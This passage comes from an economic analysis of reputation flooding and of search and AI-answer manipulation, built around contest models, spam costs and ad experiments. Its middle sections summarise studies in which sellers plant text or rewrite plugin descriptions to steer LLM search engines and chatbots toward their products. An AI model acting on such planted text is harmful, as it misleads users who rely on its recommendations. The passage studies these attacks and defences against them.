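L and H are the amounts of low-quality and high-quality content, a and b are the weights the platform's ranking gives them, and the miss rate is the share of manipulative content the filter fails to remove. With 200 low-quality pages, 20 high-quality ones, a miss rate of 10 percent and equal weights, half of what readers see is low-quality. If the ranking gives high-quality pages three times the weight, the low-quality share falls to a quarter. Zhang and Zhang count only misleading content as low-quality, so anyone using the formula to study crowding out would have to compare paid pages with independent ones instead.

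Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) measured crowding out experimentally in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*. For each of 1,000 questions, they collected ten pages that Google returned, then added twenty AI-written pages one at a time. With all twenty added, the AI-written pages made up 67 percent of the pool but filled about 80 percent of the top ten places, both with a standard keyword-matching ranker and with one built on a language model. The effect might be smaller on the live web, because the researchers had told the generator to write like an SEO specialist and the original publishers couldn't respond.

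The people who supply independent content may also stop. Someone who writes long tent reviews for 400 readers a month may give up when a flood of planted material cuts that number to 12. Volunteers who remove such material may tire of the work too. The 27 editors who watched Jeffrey Epstein's Wikipedia entry spent time undoing his team's changes that they could have spent on other articles. Researchers can measure these effects by counting the unpaid contributors active each month, or the hours of moderation a site needs for each genuine post.

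Pollock thinks this shortage of effort is the real danger to a knowledge commons. He compares it to guard duty, where one of ten people on watch can safely nap, but the city is in trouble if all ten do. The economists Joseph Stiglitz and Sanford Grossman made a related argument in 1980: if market prices reflected all available information, nobody would have a reason to pay for gathering it. Stiglitz told Fortune (2026) that AI is repeating this problem on a larger scale, and he objected to AI companies taking publishers' work without paying. In Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's model (*The Impact of AI and Digital Platforms on the Information Ecosystem*, 2025), the amount of truthful information can fall and the share of misinformation can rise unless governments regulate adequately. Unpaid copying and flooding can both drive contributors away, so a fall in their number would not show which was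 responsible.

### Putting a price on the spillover

Most of this damage is a spillover, or externality, meaning a cost or benefit that falls on people who took no part in the decision. To price an externality, economists add up what the outsiders lost, and they often divide the total by what the decision-maker earned.

A hypothetical hotel hides its bedbug complaints and wins 50 extra bookings at a profit of $60 each, or $3,000. If each guest would have paid $80 to avoid the room, the guests lose $4,000. Another 1,000 people spend an extra minute searching, which at $25 an hour costs them about $417. The public therefore loses roughly $1.50 for every dollar of the hotel's extra profit. Rival hotels lose about as much from missed bookings as the first hotel gains, so society as a whole gets almost nothing in return for the public's losses.

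Rao and Reiley (2012) estimated in *The Economics of Spam* that junk email costs American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertise have worldwide gross revenue of about $200 million. That is $100 of cost for each dollar of revenue. Their working paper of the same title gave $100 per dollar of profit, three times their ratio for car theft. Profit is smaller than revenue, so the two ratios are not equivalent, and the published one is safer to quote.

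The division is correct, but the inputs are uncertain. The economist Joshua Gans, who had discussed the paper at a conference, examined them in Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012). About $14 billion of the cost was the time users spent on spam that got past the filters, at five seconds a message and $25 an hour, and $6.5 billion was anti-spam technology. (The $14 billion implies about 1.1 billion messages a day. Gans gives 900,000, presumably a slip, since that many would cost only about $11 million a year.) The people he asked needed closer to one second, which reduces the total to $9.3 billion and the ratio to about 47, or to 31 if spammers took in $300 million, the figure he cites. On the other hand, Rao and Reiley compare American costs with worldwide revenue, which leaves out the time of spam recipients in other countries.

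Even the lowest of these ratios makes spam extremely wasteful, but they describe email as it was more than a decade ago. Reputation management has a similar cost structure, since publishing in bulk is cheap and much of the expense falls on readers and on the people who run filters. But people usually recognise spam at once and delete it, so they mainly lose time. Readers often don't recognise a flood, and the harm lies in the choices they go on to make. Spammers also earned little, whereas a reputation client may gain a great deal, so flooding could do more total harm than spam and still have a much lower ratio.

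### Hard cases

Flooding search results with accurate pages does no harm if the new pages keep the facts from the pages they displace. In an experiment by Yu and colleagues, 67 percent of the added pages were correct, compared with 52 percent of the original Google results. A chatbot answering from the flooded results was right about as often as before, roughly 68 to 70 percent of the time. Much of the original information survived because the generator made each new page by merging several originals. But a company that floods search results to protect its reputation deliberately leaves out the complaints.

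Checking for accuracy would not solve this. In tests by Yu and colleagues, a language-model ranker kept nearly all the added pages with false names and numbers out of the top ten, but it let accurate added pages take 80 percent of the places.

A flood of content on a subject nobody searches for does almost no harm to readers, but it can harm others. Few people probably wanted Eliminalia's articles about surveillance companies and pop music, but the thousands of comments promoting its fake newspapers appeared on a student group's message board. Demand can also change. An executive who expects an indictment may publish a flood of content about himself while hardly anyone is searching for his name, and the harm begins when the news breaks. AI systems may also retrieve content on subjects nobody searches for, because query fan-out can produce searches that no person would type.

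A flood of pages can also correct an error. Suppose a libelled contractor publishes thirty pages, one of which refutes the false claim. Readers gain from the refutation, and they gain again if the other pages push the falsehood down in search results, but they lose any genuine complaints pushed down with it. The net effect could be good or bad, so it helps to ask what each additional page contributes. The thirtieth page is useful to the public only if it brings the truth to someone who would otherwise have missed it. The contractor will pay for it as long as it helps sales, whether the page it displaces is false or true.

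### Was the web ever well kept?

A sceptic could reply that the open web was never a well-kept commons, so there is little to damage. Hess and Ostrom's distinction between common property and open access supports this. Under common property, a defined group holds rights to a resource and can exclude outsiders, while under open access nobody can exclude anyone. They fault Garrett Hardin, the biologist who made "the tragedy of the commons" famous in 1968, for writing as if every shared pasture were open to all. The web, where anyone can publish, resembles the open pasture he described. Only about half of the Google results that Yu and colleagues collected were correct, even before they added anything. Gans suggested that the cost of spam might be part of having a system in which strangers can write to you, and one could say the same of bad information on a web where strangers can publish.

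A reputation campaign can damage the information commons even though, as the sceptic points out, there was never a golden age. The relevant comparison is between what readers find and what they would have found on the same day without the campaign. If a results page has only two independent listings, a campaign that removes one makes the page worse. The loss may even be greater than on a page with many, since the last independent listing is worth more to a reader than the tenth.

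Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages and estimated that 24 percent of crawlable pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share had been growing by 8.1 percentage points a year since early 2025, up from 4.6 points a year in the two years before. It was 27.5 percent on the sites with the weakest links and 11.6 percent on the most prominent ones. These figures do not measure manipulation, because much of this text may be honest, such as a small restaurant's description of itself. But with AI text spreading this quickly, using the web of 2020 as a baseline would mean blaming reputation campaigns for changes that had other causes.

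The answer also depends on which campaigns one imagines removing. Suppose ten rival firms have each published ten web pages, and these hundred pages fill the first ten pages of search results. If one firm's pages were removed, its rivals' pages would still fill the first page of results, so each firm could truthfully say that its own campaign had not pushed any independent review off that page. If all hundred were removed, the reviews would return to the top.

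## Why firms flood even when all of them lose

The ten rival firms in the example have each paid for their pages, and none stands out. All ten would be better off if nobody had started, yet any one of them would lose by stopping alone. Economists treat such situations as contests, in which several parties spend money to win a larger share of a prize. The American economist Gordon Tullock set out the standard version in 1980 in his work on lobbying. Modelling the competition for buyers' attention as a Tullock contest can show when flooding is profitable and how cheaper writing affects it. The model uses invented numbers for illustration and does not forecast any real market.

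### A contest for buyers' attention

Suppose n firms sell similar products, and together they can earn V from the buyers who look for such a product online. The buyers find h units of independent content, where a unit might be a page, a post or a review. This content treats the firms equally, so each firm has h/n units in its favour before it does anything. A firm can add x units of its own at a cost of c each. T is all the visible content, independent and paid. If each firm's sales follow its share of that content, the firm earns

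V × (x + h/n) / T − c × x

Each further unit raises the firm's share by less than the one before, because T grows as well. The extra revenue from one more unit is V × (T − x − h/n) / T², and the firm keeps publishing until this falls to c. Since the firms are alike, each ends up with an equal share of the visible content, so x + h/n equals T/n. Putting that into the condition gives

V × (n − 1) / (n × T) = c, and therefore T = V × (n − 1) / (n × c)

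The formula applies when it gives a T larger than h. Otherwise even the first unit would cost more than it earned, so nobody would publish.

With four firms, a prize of 100 and 10 units of independent content, T is 75/c when the unit cost c is below 7.5. At a cost of 7.5 or more, nobody floods and each firm nets 25. At a cost of 1, T is 75. Each firm adds 16.25 units, and independent content makes up 13 percent of what buyers can see. Each firm still gets a quarter of the sales, worth 25, but spends 16.25 to keep them and nets only 8.75.

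A firm that refused to take part would do worse. If the other three went on publishing 16.25 units each, the abstainer would have 2.5 units out of 58.75 and would net 4.3. Once its rivals adjusted, they would each publish about 19 units, and the abstainer's net would fall to 3.7. Breaking a truce is very profitable. If all four firms had abstained and one began to flood, it would publish about 17 units, take 73 percent of the sales and net 55 instead of 25.

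| Cost of a unit | Visible content | Independent share | Total spent by the four firms | Each firm nets | A lone abstainer nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 or more | 10 | 100% | 0 | 25 | Nobody floods |
| 3 | 25 | 40% | 45 | 13.75 | 11.8 |
| 1 | 75 | 13% | 65 | 8.75 | 4.3 |
| 0.1 | 750 | 1.3% | 74 | 6.5 | 0.4 |

In this example, when the cost of a unit falls from 1 to 0.1, the firms publish more than ten times as much and their combined bill rises from 65 to 74. Each firm nets 6.25 + 2.5c, where c is the cost of a unit, so every fall in cost leaves all of them poorer. Clients of reputation firms may likewise be spending the savings from cheaper writing on more articles, which would be another reason why those firms' fees have not clearly fallen.

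T does not depend on h as long as the firms are flooding. If half the independent reviewers stopped posting, the firms would publish enough extra to keep T at 75, and the independent share would halve to 7 percent. Doubling the number of independent reviews would double their share, because the firms would cut back by the same amount. In this model volunteers and advertisers compete for the same limited space, even though anyone can add a page to the web.

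### Unequal reputations and a firm with no rivals

Real reviews favour some firms over others, which helps buyers tell which firm is better. Suppose 7 of the 10 independent units favour one firm and the other three firms have 1 each. Without flooding, the best-liked firm earns 70 and the others earn 10 each. With flooding, if each unit costs 1 to publish, all four firms end up with 18.75 visible units and a quarter of the sales. The best-liked firm publishes 11.75 units and the others publish 17.75 each, so its better reviews save it 6 in publishing costs. If each unit costs 0.1, they save it only 0.6. Buyers who compare firms by the amount of favourable material about each can no longer tell which one the reviewers preferred.

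Not every firm loses in this version. Each firm nets V/n² plus c times its own stock of favourable independent content. With four firms and very cheap text, a firm gains from the arms race if it started with less than about a sixteenth of the favourable content. A newcomer that nobody has reviewed can be seen only by flooding, and it may keep flooding even if every established rival would prefer that everyone stop.

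The formula for T also gives zero when n is 1, because a firm without rivals already has the whole prize. It therefore doesn't cover clients who hire reputation firms to bury criticism. Suppose a single firm publishes x units of content against h = 10 units of hostile independent content, and wins sales in proportion to its share of what buyers see. It earns V × x / (x + h) − c × x, and its best choice makes T equal to the square root of V × h / c. Independent content then makes up 32 percent of the total at a cost of 1 and 10 percent at a cost of 0.1. At a cost of 1, the firm nets about 47 by flooding and would earn nothing if it published nothing. Only its buyers lose, so the firm doesn't face the prisoner's dilemma that rival firms do. Competition among firms makes the flood larger and less profitable for them.

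### What a filter has to achieve

Platforms remove some manipulative content but miss a share m, the miss rate. A firm that wants one visible unit must pay for 1/m units, so a visible unit costs c/m. Putting this into the formula multiplies T by m:

T = m × V × (n − 1) / (n × c)

As before, this holds only while T exceeds h. At a cost of 1, a miss rate of 20 percent lowers T from 75 to 15, and two-thirds of what buyers see is independent. If the cost then drops to 0.1 and the filter stays the same, T rises to 150 and the independent share drops below 7 percent. To undo a tenfold fall in cost, the platform has to cut its miss rate tenfold. Here it would have to catch 98 of every 100 planted units instead of 80, and 998 of every 1,000 after another tenfold fall.

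The flooding firms would gain from a filter that applied equally to all of them. At a cost of 1 and a miss rate of 20 percent, each firm nets 18.75, more than twice what it nets without a filter. A firm may therefore sincerely support stricter enforcement but keep flooding until it takes effect.

A single miss rate is a simplification, because filters catch some kinds of content much more easily than others. The language-model ranker that Yu and colleagues tested was far better at stopping false pages than accurate ones, so filters may miss accurate self-praise far more often than lies.

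### What the model takes for granted

The results depend on several assumptions, and some of them are easier to test than others.

| Assumption | What changes if it is wrong | Evidence that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Sales follow volume, whoever wrote the content | If buyers give manufactured praise less weight, a unit earns less and firms publish fewer | Experiments on readers; studies of fake reviews and sales |
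| The prize stays the same size | If buyers lose trust and leave the market, firms lose more than they spend | Experiments with AI answers |
| Independent contributors carry on | If they give up, the independent share falls further | Little direct evidence |
| A unit costs the same everywhere | Floods gather where placement is cheapest | Studies of search results and of the sources that AI answers cite |
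| The filter's miss rate does not react to the firms | Firms spend money on evasion and the miss rate rises | Platforms' enforcement records |
| Firms know what a unit earns | Firms may spend far too much or too little | Advertising experiments |

The assumption that sales follow volume matters most. If buyers ignored everything a firm published about itself, V would in effect be zero for paid content and no firm would flood. Partial discounting, where readers give less weight to favourable content they suspect was manufactured, only reduces the return. If everyone counts a paid unit as half an independent one, each effective unit costs twice as much, but firms will still flood whenever the cost is low enough.

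The proportional rule also makes the contest more stable than some real ones. *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* (Dekel, Madmon and colleagues, 2026) models publishers who rewrite their pages so that an AI system will cite them. Each publisher gains from being cited and is penalized for drifting from its original message. When only the page closest to the answer is cited, some versions of the game never settle, because some publisher can always gain by rewriting again. In the paper's simulations, rewriting usually settled down when the system spread citations more smoothly. But the most stable rules were not always the best for users and publishers taken together, so a platform that wants stability may have to give up some quality.

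### Experiments with competing sellers

Most tests of manipulation change one page and leave competing pages unchanged. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, also tested what happens when competitors respond. They built a site with 50 pages for invented cameras, books and news outlets, and put text meant to sway a language model on some of the pages. Then they asked Bing Copilot and Perplexity, two search engines that answer in prose, to search the site and recommend something.

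A manipulator acting alone did well. Bing recommended an invented camera in 34.0 percent of trials when it competed with real ones from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm. Manipulation raised this to 59.4 percent, compared with 57.9 percent for the real cameras. Manipulation therefore made up for the invented camera's lack of reputation, much as flooding does for the newcomer in the contest model.

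The researchers then used four competing listings and varied how many were manipulated. An honest seller could raise its chance of being recommended by manipulating its listing, whatever the others did. But when manipulation spread, all the sellers did worse than when nobody manipulated. Claude 3 Opus, the Anthropic model behind one version of Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything after processing several manipulated pages.

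The same pattern appeared with plugins, add-ons through which a chatbot calls an outside service. Claude 3 Opus normally picked a news plugin that drew on many outlets, but a single outlet could get its own plugin picked instead by manipulating the plugin's description. When several outlets did so, Claude chose the neutral plugin or none. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, mostly ignored the neutral plugin. With that model, each outlet always had a reason to manipulate its description, but the manipulated plugins were selected less often when several competed.

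In the contest model, firms lose only what they spend. For these sellers, the prize also shrank, because the system stopped making recommendations. The evidence is limited because the prompts named the researchers' own site, which ordinary users would not do, and the products date from early 2024. Microsoft acknowledged the weakness and began to add protections. The sellers also competed by varying the kind of text on each page, whereas defensive flooding relies on the amount of text. The experiment is therefore good evidence about incentives between rivals but weak evidence about the size of any flood on the live web.

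Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025), in *C-SEO Bench*, tested milder methods on a larger scale, using more than 1,900 queries and 16,000 documents on shopping, video games, books, general web questions, news and debates. A language model rewrote documents in nine ways, such as making them more fluent or adding statistics, with no hidden instructions. They then measured how many places earlier an AI answer cited the rewritten version.

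Rewriting a single document rarely helped. Of 54 combinations of method and area, only three gave a statistically significant gain with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and none did with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The best method put a short summary at the start of the document and moved it up by about a third of a place in shopping queries. Giving the model the same kind of document ahead of the other search results moved it up by almost 2.8 places. A high rank in ordinary search therefore mattered much more than wording.

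Puerto and colleagues then raised the number of rewritten documents from one in ten to all ten, using the two best methods in shopping and video games. The average gain per adopter fell steadily towards zero. At full adoption it has to be close to zero whatever the method, because ten documents competing for ten positions cannot all move up. The steady decline before that point is more informative, since it means that a firm's early results will overstate what the same method achieves once rivals copy it.

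Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, surveyed 45 studies of how to get content into AI answers and warned against relying on tests with a single optimiser. The most quoted figure in the field, a gain in visibility of up to 40 percent, comes from a test in which one source out of five changed its text and the other four did not. Such a test cannot predict what happens when everybody adopts the method. Martinez recommends testing several levels of adoption, such as 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of documents, and measuring how much visibility the unoptimised documents lose. Martinez rates the evidence that competition erodes individual gains as moderate, because few studies have looked at the real web.

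### Zero-sum contests and prisoner's dilemmas

Puerto and colleagues describe optimisation for AI answers as a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is another's loss. If everybody optimises, they all end up where they began. Nestaas and colleagues describe manipulation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if they had all held back.

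A cost of optimising is enough to turn a contest that leaves firms no better off into one that leaves them all worse off. Suppose two firms share sales of 100, and a firm that optimises alone wins 70. The table shows the first firm's sales minus any optimising cost, both when optimising is free and when it costs 10.

| The firm | Its rival | Net if optimising is free | Net if it costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
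| Holds back | Holds back | 50 | 50 |
| Optimises | Holds back | 70 | 60 |
| Holds back | Optimises | 30 | 30 |
| Optimises | Optimises | 50 | 40 |

In both columns the firm does better by optimising, whatever its rival does. Two firms that both optimise are no worse off than two that hold back if optimising is free, but each is 10 worse off if it costs 10. Puerto and colleagues did not count the cost of rewriting, so their result is compatible with a dilemma in which the stakes are small. In the contest model, cheaper AI text does not move firms back towards the free column, because firms can choose how much to publish and they publish more when the price falls.

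The contest also differs from the table in that a firm can be outspent. In a true prisoner's dilemma, joining in is always the better choice. In the contest, at a cost of 1, a firm whose rivals already had 100 units on display would do best to publish nothing, because winning back a worthwhile share would take too many units. Very large floods by a few companies may therefore drive smaller ones out, which would make the field look calmer without making it more informative.

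Neither term describes the effect on readers, who are not players in the game. A rewriting contest that is zero-sum for firms could help readers if it made pages clearer, or hurt them if it made pages longer and more alike.

### When the same rivals meet again

Firms that compete for the same searches month after month can sustain a truce, because a firm that breaks it can expect retaliation. Hu (2025), in *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*, worked out when that threat is strong enough to prevent manipulation. In the model, two firms share one market in each period and decide whether to manipulate an AI search engine. An attempt succeeds with probability p and costs k, measured as a share of one period's market. A firm that succeeds alone takes the whole market. If both succeed, they split a market that has shrunk to a fraction β of its value, because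 users get worse answers.

With p at 0.5, k at 0.1 and β at 0.4, two firms that hold back get 0.5 each. A lone manipulator gets 0.65 on average and leaves its rival 0.25. If both manipulate, each gets 0.325, so a single round is a prisoner's dilemma. Hu then supposes that after one breach both firms manipulate for ever. Let δ be the value today of a dollar of profit in the next period. Restraint pays for both firms if

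δ ≥ (p − 2k) / (p + (1 − β) × p²)

With these numbers the threshold is 0.46, so restraint holds between firms that value next period's dollar at 46 cents or more today. Cheap or reusable tools make restraint harder to sustain. If the cost of an attempt falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the threshold rises to 0.74. If the firm pays the cost of 0.1 only once, as it might for reusable software, the threshold is 0.67.

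An established company can easily meet even the 0.74 threshold if a period lasts a week or a month, so impatience is unlikely to be the main obstacle to restraint. The obstacle is more likely that firms cannot see whether their rivals have manipulated. Hu assumes that each firm sees this at the end of every period, and presents the assumption as the best case for cooperation, since real firms see only rankings, citations and traffic. A firm that drops two places cannot tell whether its rival has flooded the results, written a better page or benefited from a change at the search engine. Defensive flooding is even harder to police, because outsiders can seldom tell it from an ordinary burst of marketing.

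Restraint is harder to sustain when firms are unequal, because it lasts only if the firm most tempted to flood holds back. In Hu's model, that is the firm with the better chance of success, lower costs or a shorter time horizon. A company that expects an indictment or plans to close next year has little to fear from retaliation.

Hu's most surprising result concerns defences that lower the success rate. Suppose δ is 0.6, β is 0.4, and an attempt that succeeds with probability p costs 0.1 × p, so that weaker attempts are cheaper. Over the long run, a firm that breaks the truce gains or loses the following amount compared with a firm that keeps it, again in units of one period's market:

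(0.2 × p − 0.36 × p²) / 0.8

A firm that manipulates loses 0.14 if its attempts succeed 90 percent of the time, because permanent retaliation with such effective methods would ruin the market for both firms. It gains the most, 0.035, at a success rate of about 28 percent. A search engine that cut the success rate from 90 to 28 percent would therefore make manipulation profitable when it had not been. If firms can choose how hard to try, they would choose 28 percent anyway, so a cap at 50 percent would not affect them. Even a cap at 5 percent would leave a gain of about 0.01, because attempts at that level cost almost nothing.

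This result differs from that of the contest model, in which a lower miss rate always reduces the flood, because the two models treat the cost of failure differently. In the contest a firm pays for every unit, including those that the filter removes. In Hu's example a firm that settles for a low success rate also pays very little. If every attempt cost a fixed 0.02 whatever its chance of success, a cap at 5 percent would be enough to stop manipulation in his model too. Defences therefore work best when failure is expensive, and Hu recommends penalties for attempts whether or not they succeed. He also suggests designing search engines so that answers become much worse when several firms manipulate them, which would strengthen the threat of retaliation. Users would bear most of the harm, so this is a poor way to protect public information.

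### Paying to defend one's own name

No experiment has switched a whole industry's reputation campaigns off and on, but search advertising offers a close comparison. Many companies buy advertisements on searches for their own names, partly to keep rivals out of the top position, even though their websites usually come first in the free results just below. Unlike defensive flooding, these advertisements are labeled, but in both cases the firm pays for a position it would hold for free if rivals stayed away. The advertisements also leave exact records of clicks and prices.

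In March 2012 eBay stopped paying for advertisements on Microsoft's and Yahoo's search engines for searches that contained its name, but kept paying for them on Google as a comparison. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2013), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, report that eBay kept 99.5 percent of the clicks, because people who no longer saw the advertisement used the free link instead. The margin of error was several percentage points, so a loss of 3 or 4 percent would also fit the data. In January 2013 eBay switched off the same kind of advertisement in eight of Germany's 16 states and found no measurable effect on sales, although a test with so few regions could have missed a small effect.

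Blake and colleagues point out that companies often defend such spending as protection against competitors, which makes it a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Two rivals would both save money if neither bought ads on its own name or the other's, but each is tempted to take some of the other's traffic, and the search engine collects the fees. However, no rivals moved in after eBay stopped buying such ads, so eBay, at least, did not need the protection.

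Rivals do advertise on other brands' names. Simonov, Nosko and Rao (2018), in *Competition and Crowd-Out for Brand Keywords in Sponsored Search*, ran large experiments on Bing, with data from thousands of brands. When no rival was advertising, a brand's ad on its own name raised its clicks by only 1 to 4 percent. When rivals' ads appeared below the brand's own, they took 1 to 5 percent of its clicks. But among brands that faced rivals and chose not to advertise, rivals took 18 to 42 percent.

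That last range compares different brands, and those that choose not to advertise may be unusual. Simonov and Hill (2018), in *Competitive Advertising on Brand Search*, avoided this problem by using a small part of Bing's traffic where the search engine randomized the number and order of advertisements. Across 1,459 brands, rivals took 6 to 20 percent of searches when the brand's advertisement was missing from the top position and 1 to 3 percent when it was there. The published version (Simonov and Hill, 2021) narrowed the higher range to between 6 and 15 percent of clicks.

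Much of this traffic is worth little to the rivals who take it. In the 2018 version, about 43 percent of the people who clicked a rival's advertisement in the top position returned to Bing within 30 seconds, compared with about 6 percent of those who clicked the brand's own link. Simonov and Hill attribute roughly a third of the quick returns to the kind of people who click rivals' links. The rest are consistent with confusion, since some searchers who had already decided where to go probably mistook the first link for the one they wanted. These searchers lose 3 to 12 seconds each, a small spillover per person.

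Defence also costs more than the price per click suggests. A click on a brand's own advertisement costs about $0.23 on average, but many of those clicks would have come through the free link anyway. Each click that the brand would otherwise have lost costs between $0.60 and $1.03, depending on how many rivals advertise, so the brand pays for roughly three to five clicks to save one. Simonov and Hill conclude that defence protects traffic, and the earlier experiments found a strongly positive return on it. Both findings fit a prisoner's dilemma, in which the spending makes sense for each firm but most of it would be unnecessary if no rival advertised.

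Search advertising is an imperfect parallel to flooding. Bing and Google show at most four advertisements above the free results, so a rival can take only a few places, whereas nothing limits the number of articles it can publish. The auction also rewards relevance, which lets a brand buy the top position under its own name cheaply. A reputation client has no such advantage over a newspaper. Both differences suggest contests over unlabelled content could be more wasteful than contests over advertisements, but nobody has measured and compared the two.

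Companies often do not know how much their defence earns. Blake and colleagues studied eBay's advertisements on searches that did not mention its name. An ordinary comparison of spending and sales implied a return of more than 4,000 percent, but their experiment found a return of minus 63 percent. The comparison was wrong because most of the people who clicked were regular customers who would have bought anyway. A client of a reputation firm has more trouble measuring its return, since it can seldom leave its search results alone in one region for comparison, and it hears about the campaign's success mainly from the people it is paying.

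Firms are slow to act on better evidence. Rao and Simonov (2018), in *Firms’ Reactions to Public Information on Business Practices*, tracked about 1,000 companies' advertising on Bing before and after the business press reported the eBay result in March 2013. eBay went on to save more than $50 million a year, but among companies that, like eBay, faced no rival advertisements on their names, only about 11 percent stopped advertising in response. Most of those companies could already have estimated the effect of their advertising from sharp swings in their own spending, but the size of that effect did not predict whether they kept advertising. Rao and Simonov suspect that marketing managers have little reason to discover that their past budgets were wasted. If so, some defensive spending is habit and would continue even if every rival gave up.

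Caution is a more defensible reason to continue. In the same data, rivals were 8.4 percentage points more likely to advertise on a brand's name when the brand itself did not. A company that sees no rival ads therefore cannot tell whether nobody wants its customers or its own ad is keeping competitors away. It can find out only by stopping for a while and risking losing customers.

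## Whether readers correct for manipulation

The contest model assumes that sales depend on the amount of favourable content about each firm, whoever wrote it. Real buyers may discount some of that content, because most adults know that companies praise themselves. Someone who finds ten admiring profiles of an ambassador may conclude only that he has a publicist. If readers expect flooding and allow for it, firms waste their money but the public knows as much as it did before. This is the best argument that flooding does little harm, and economists worked out its logic before online reviews existed.

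### Signal jamming

The Finnish economist Bengt Holmström, who shared the 2016 Nobel prize, studied managers who want to look talented. An employer cannot observe talent, only results:

result = talent + effort + luck

A manager can work harder to improve his results, hoping the employer will credit his talent. The employer expects this, estimates how much effort such a manager would make, and subtracts it before judging him. The extra effort doesn't fool the employer, but the manager still has to make it, because the employer would subtract the same amount if he slacked, and he would look less talented than he is. Economists call this signal jamming, in which someone distorts the evidence that others use to judge him, and they know he does it but cannot see how much. *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrects some mathematical errors in Holmström's paper,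 and the results stay qualitatively the same.

The same argument applies to star ratings. Suppose three hotels deserve 3.2, 3.8 and 4.4 stars, and each buys enough praise to add 0.4. Travellers see 3.6, 4.2 and 4.8, subtract 0.4 and get the correct ratings. If the middle hotel stopped buying praise, its rating would fall to 3.8, and travellers would still subtract 0.4 and take it for a 3.4, so all three keep paying.

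Dellarocas (2006), in *Strategic Manipulation of Internet Opinion Forums*, found such a "rat race" in a broad class of markets. If the honest opinions on a forum are precise enough, firms of every quality would be better off if nobody could manipulate it, yet each firm has to manipulate it or buyers will underestimate the firm's quality. He also concluded that as honest users contribute more, firms have more to gain than consumers from filters that make manipulation more expensive. Similarly, in the contest model, a filter that applied to everyone raised the flooding firms' profits.

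For the public to lose nothing, readers must know how much firms inflate their reputations, and all firms must inflate them by the same amount. Neither condition is needed if readers can recognise firm-made content, because they can then ignore it, however much there is and whoever paid for it.

### How much to subtract

In principle a reader can undo the inflation of an average rating exactly. If a business has N reviews with a mean of M stars, and k of them are bought five-star reviews, the honest mean is

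(N × M − 5 × k) / (N − k)

The café that bought 30 reviews to lift its rating from 3.6 to 4.2 has 70 reviews in all. A reader who knows that 30 are false can work out the original 3.6. One who guesses 20 gets 3.9, and one who guesses 40 gets 3.1. The guess affects the reader's estimate about as much as the displayed rating does, and nothing on the page helps the reader guess correctly.

Aköz, Arbatli and Celik (2020), in *Manipulation through Biased Product Reviews*, accept that many shoppers expect reviews to be too kind but think most would struggle to say by how much. In their model, though, buyers correctly anticipate how much good and bad firms would inflate their reviews, which is a generous assumption. Buyers might learn the usual amount of inflation by comparing what they read with what they got. But this takes time, and a correction learned when articles cost $300 each is likely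 to be too small once they cost almost nothing.

Readers who misjudge how much ratings are inflated can still rank firms correctly if every firm inflates equally. A traveller choosing between two hotels doesn't need to know whether to subtract 0.2 or 0.6 stars, because the better hotel still has the higher rating. She needs the right figure only to decide whether either hotel is better than staying with family. But inflation can't be equal near the top of a scale. A hotel with an honest rating of 4.8 out of 5 can't add 0.4 stars, so the best hotels end up with nearly the same rating.

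### Firms that game better than others

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, ask what happens when firms differ in two hidden ways. One is true quality, which determines how a firm would look if nobody were trying to impress anyone. The other is gaming ability, which covers skill at manipulation, money to spend on it and willingness to cheat. What readers see is

visible rating = true quality + stakes × gaming ability

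The stakes are higher when a good rating is worth more or when ratings are easier to change. If all firms were equally able to manipulate their ratings, manipulation would raise every rating by the same amount, and readers could subtract it whatever the stakes. When that ability varies, readers can't tell whether a high rating comes from quality or manipulation.

Suppose one hotel deserves 4.2 stars and never manipulates its rating, while a rival deserves 3.8 and is good at manipulation. At low stakes, the rival adds 0.2 and still ranks below the better hotel. If the stakes quadruple, it adds 0.8 and shows 4.6. A traveller who knows that hotels inflate their ratings by 0.4 on average subtracts 0.4 from both and picks the worse hotel.

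A standard statistical formula shows how quickly the information drains away. If quality and gaming ability vary equally and are unrelated, the share of the differences in ratings that reflects real differences in quality is

1 / (1 + stakes²)

The share is 80 percent at stakes of 0.5, 50 percent at 1 and 20 percent at 2. Even the most careful reader cannot learn more than this from the ratings.

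Readers who rely less on ratings somewhat reduce firms' incentive to inflate them. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models this interaction, with search rankings and paid reviews among its examples. In one numerical case, the two sides reach equilibrium when a one-point difference in the visible rating moves the reader's estimate by 0.68 points. The average squared error of that estimate is 32% of what it would be if readers ignored ratings. In the same case, taking ratings at face value would be no better than ignoring them.

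A weight of 0.59 would reduce the error slightly further, to 0.29, because firms would manipulate less. No single reader has a reason to choose it, since one person's scepticism doesn't change what firms do. A search engine or review site could choose it for everyone, but it would have to keep the weight at 0.59 even though, once firms manipulated less, 0.74 would fit its data better.

*Muddled Information* also finds that showing the same behaviour to more observers can make it less informative for those already watching. A hiking forum might be an example. While only hikers read it, a tent maker gains little by planting praise there. If chatbots begin to quote the forum to millions of shoppers, planting praise becomes much more profitable, and the hikers lose a source they could rely on.

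More trustworthy ratings can also attract manipulation. Gans and Kominers, in *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank*, find that partly cleaning up a measure increases gaming if most of the measure's variation comes from gaming and a better score earns a better price. In a simple version, a score equals quality plus g times gaming, and quality and gaming vary equally. Readers' trust in the score is then 1 / (1 + g²), and the reward for gaming is g times that trust. Cutting g from 3 to 1 raises the reward from 0.3 to 0.5, because trust rises fivefold while g falls to a third. Cutting g further, to 0.5, lowers the reward to 0.4. If the market instead allocates a fixed number of places by rank, Gans and Kominers find that cleaning up never increases gaming. Partial filtering may thus be riskier for star ratings, when they let a hotel charge more, than for the ten places on a results page.

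### What a favourable page is worth

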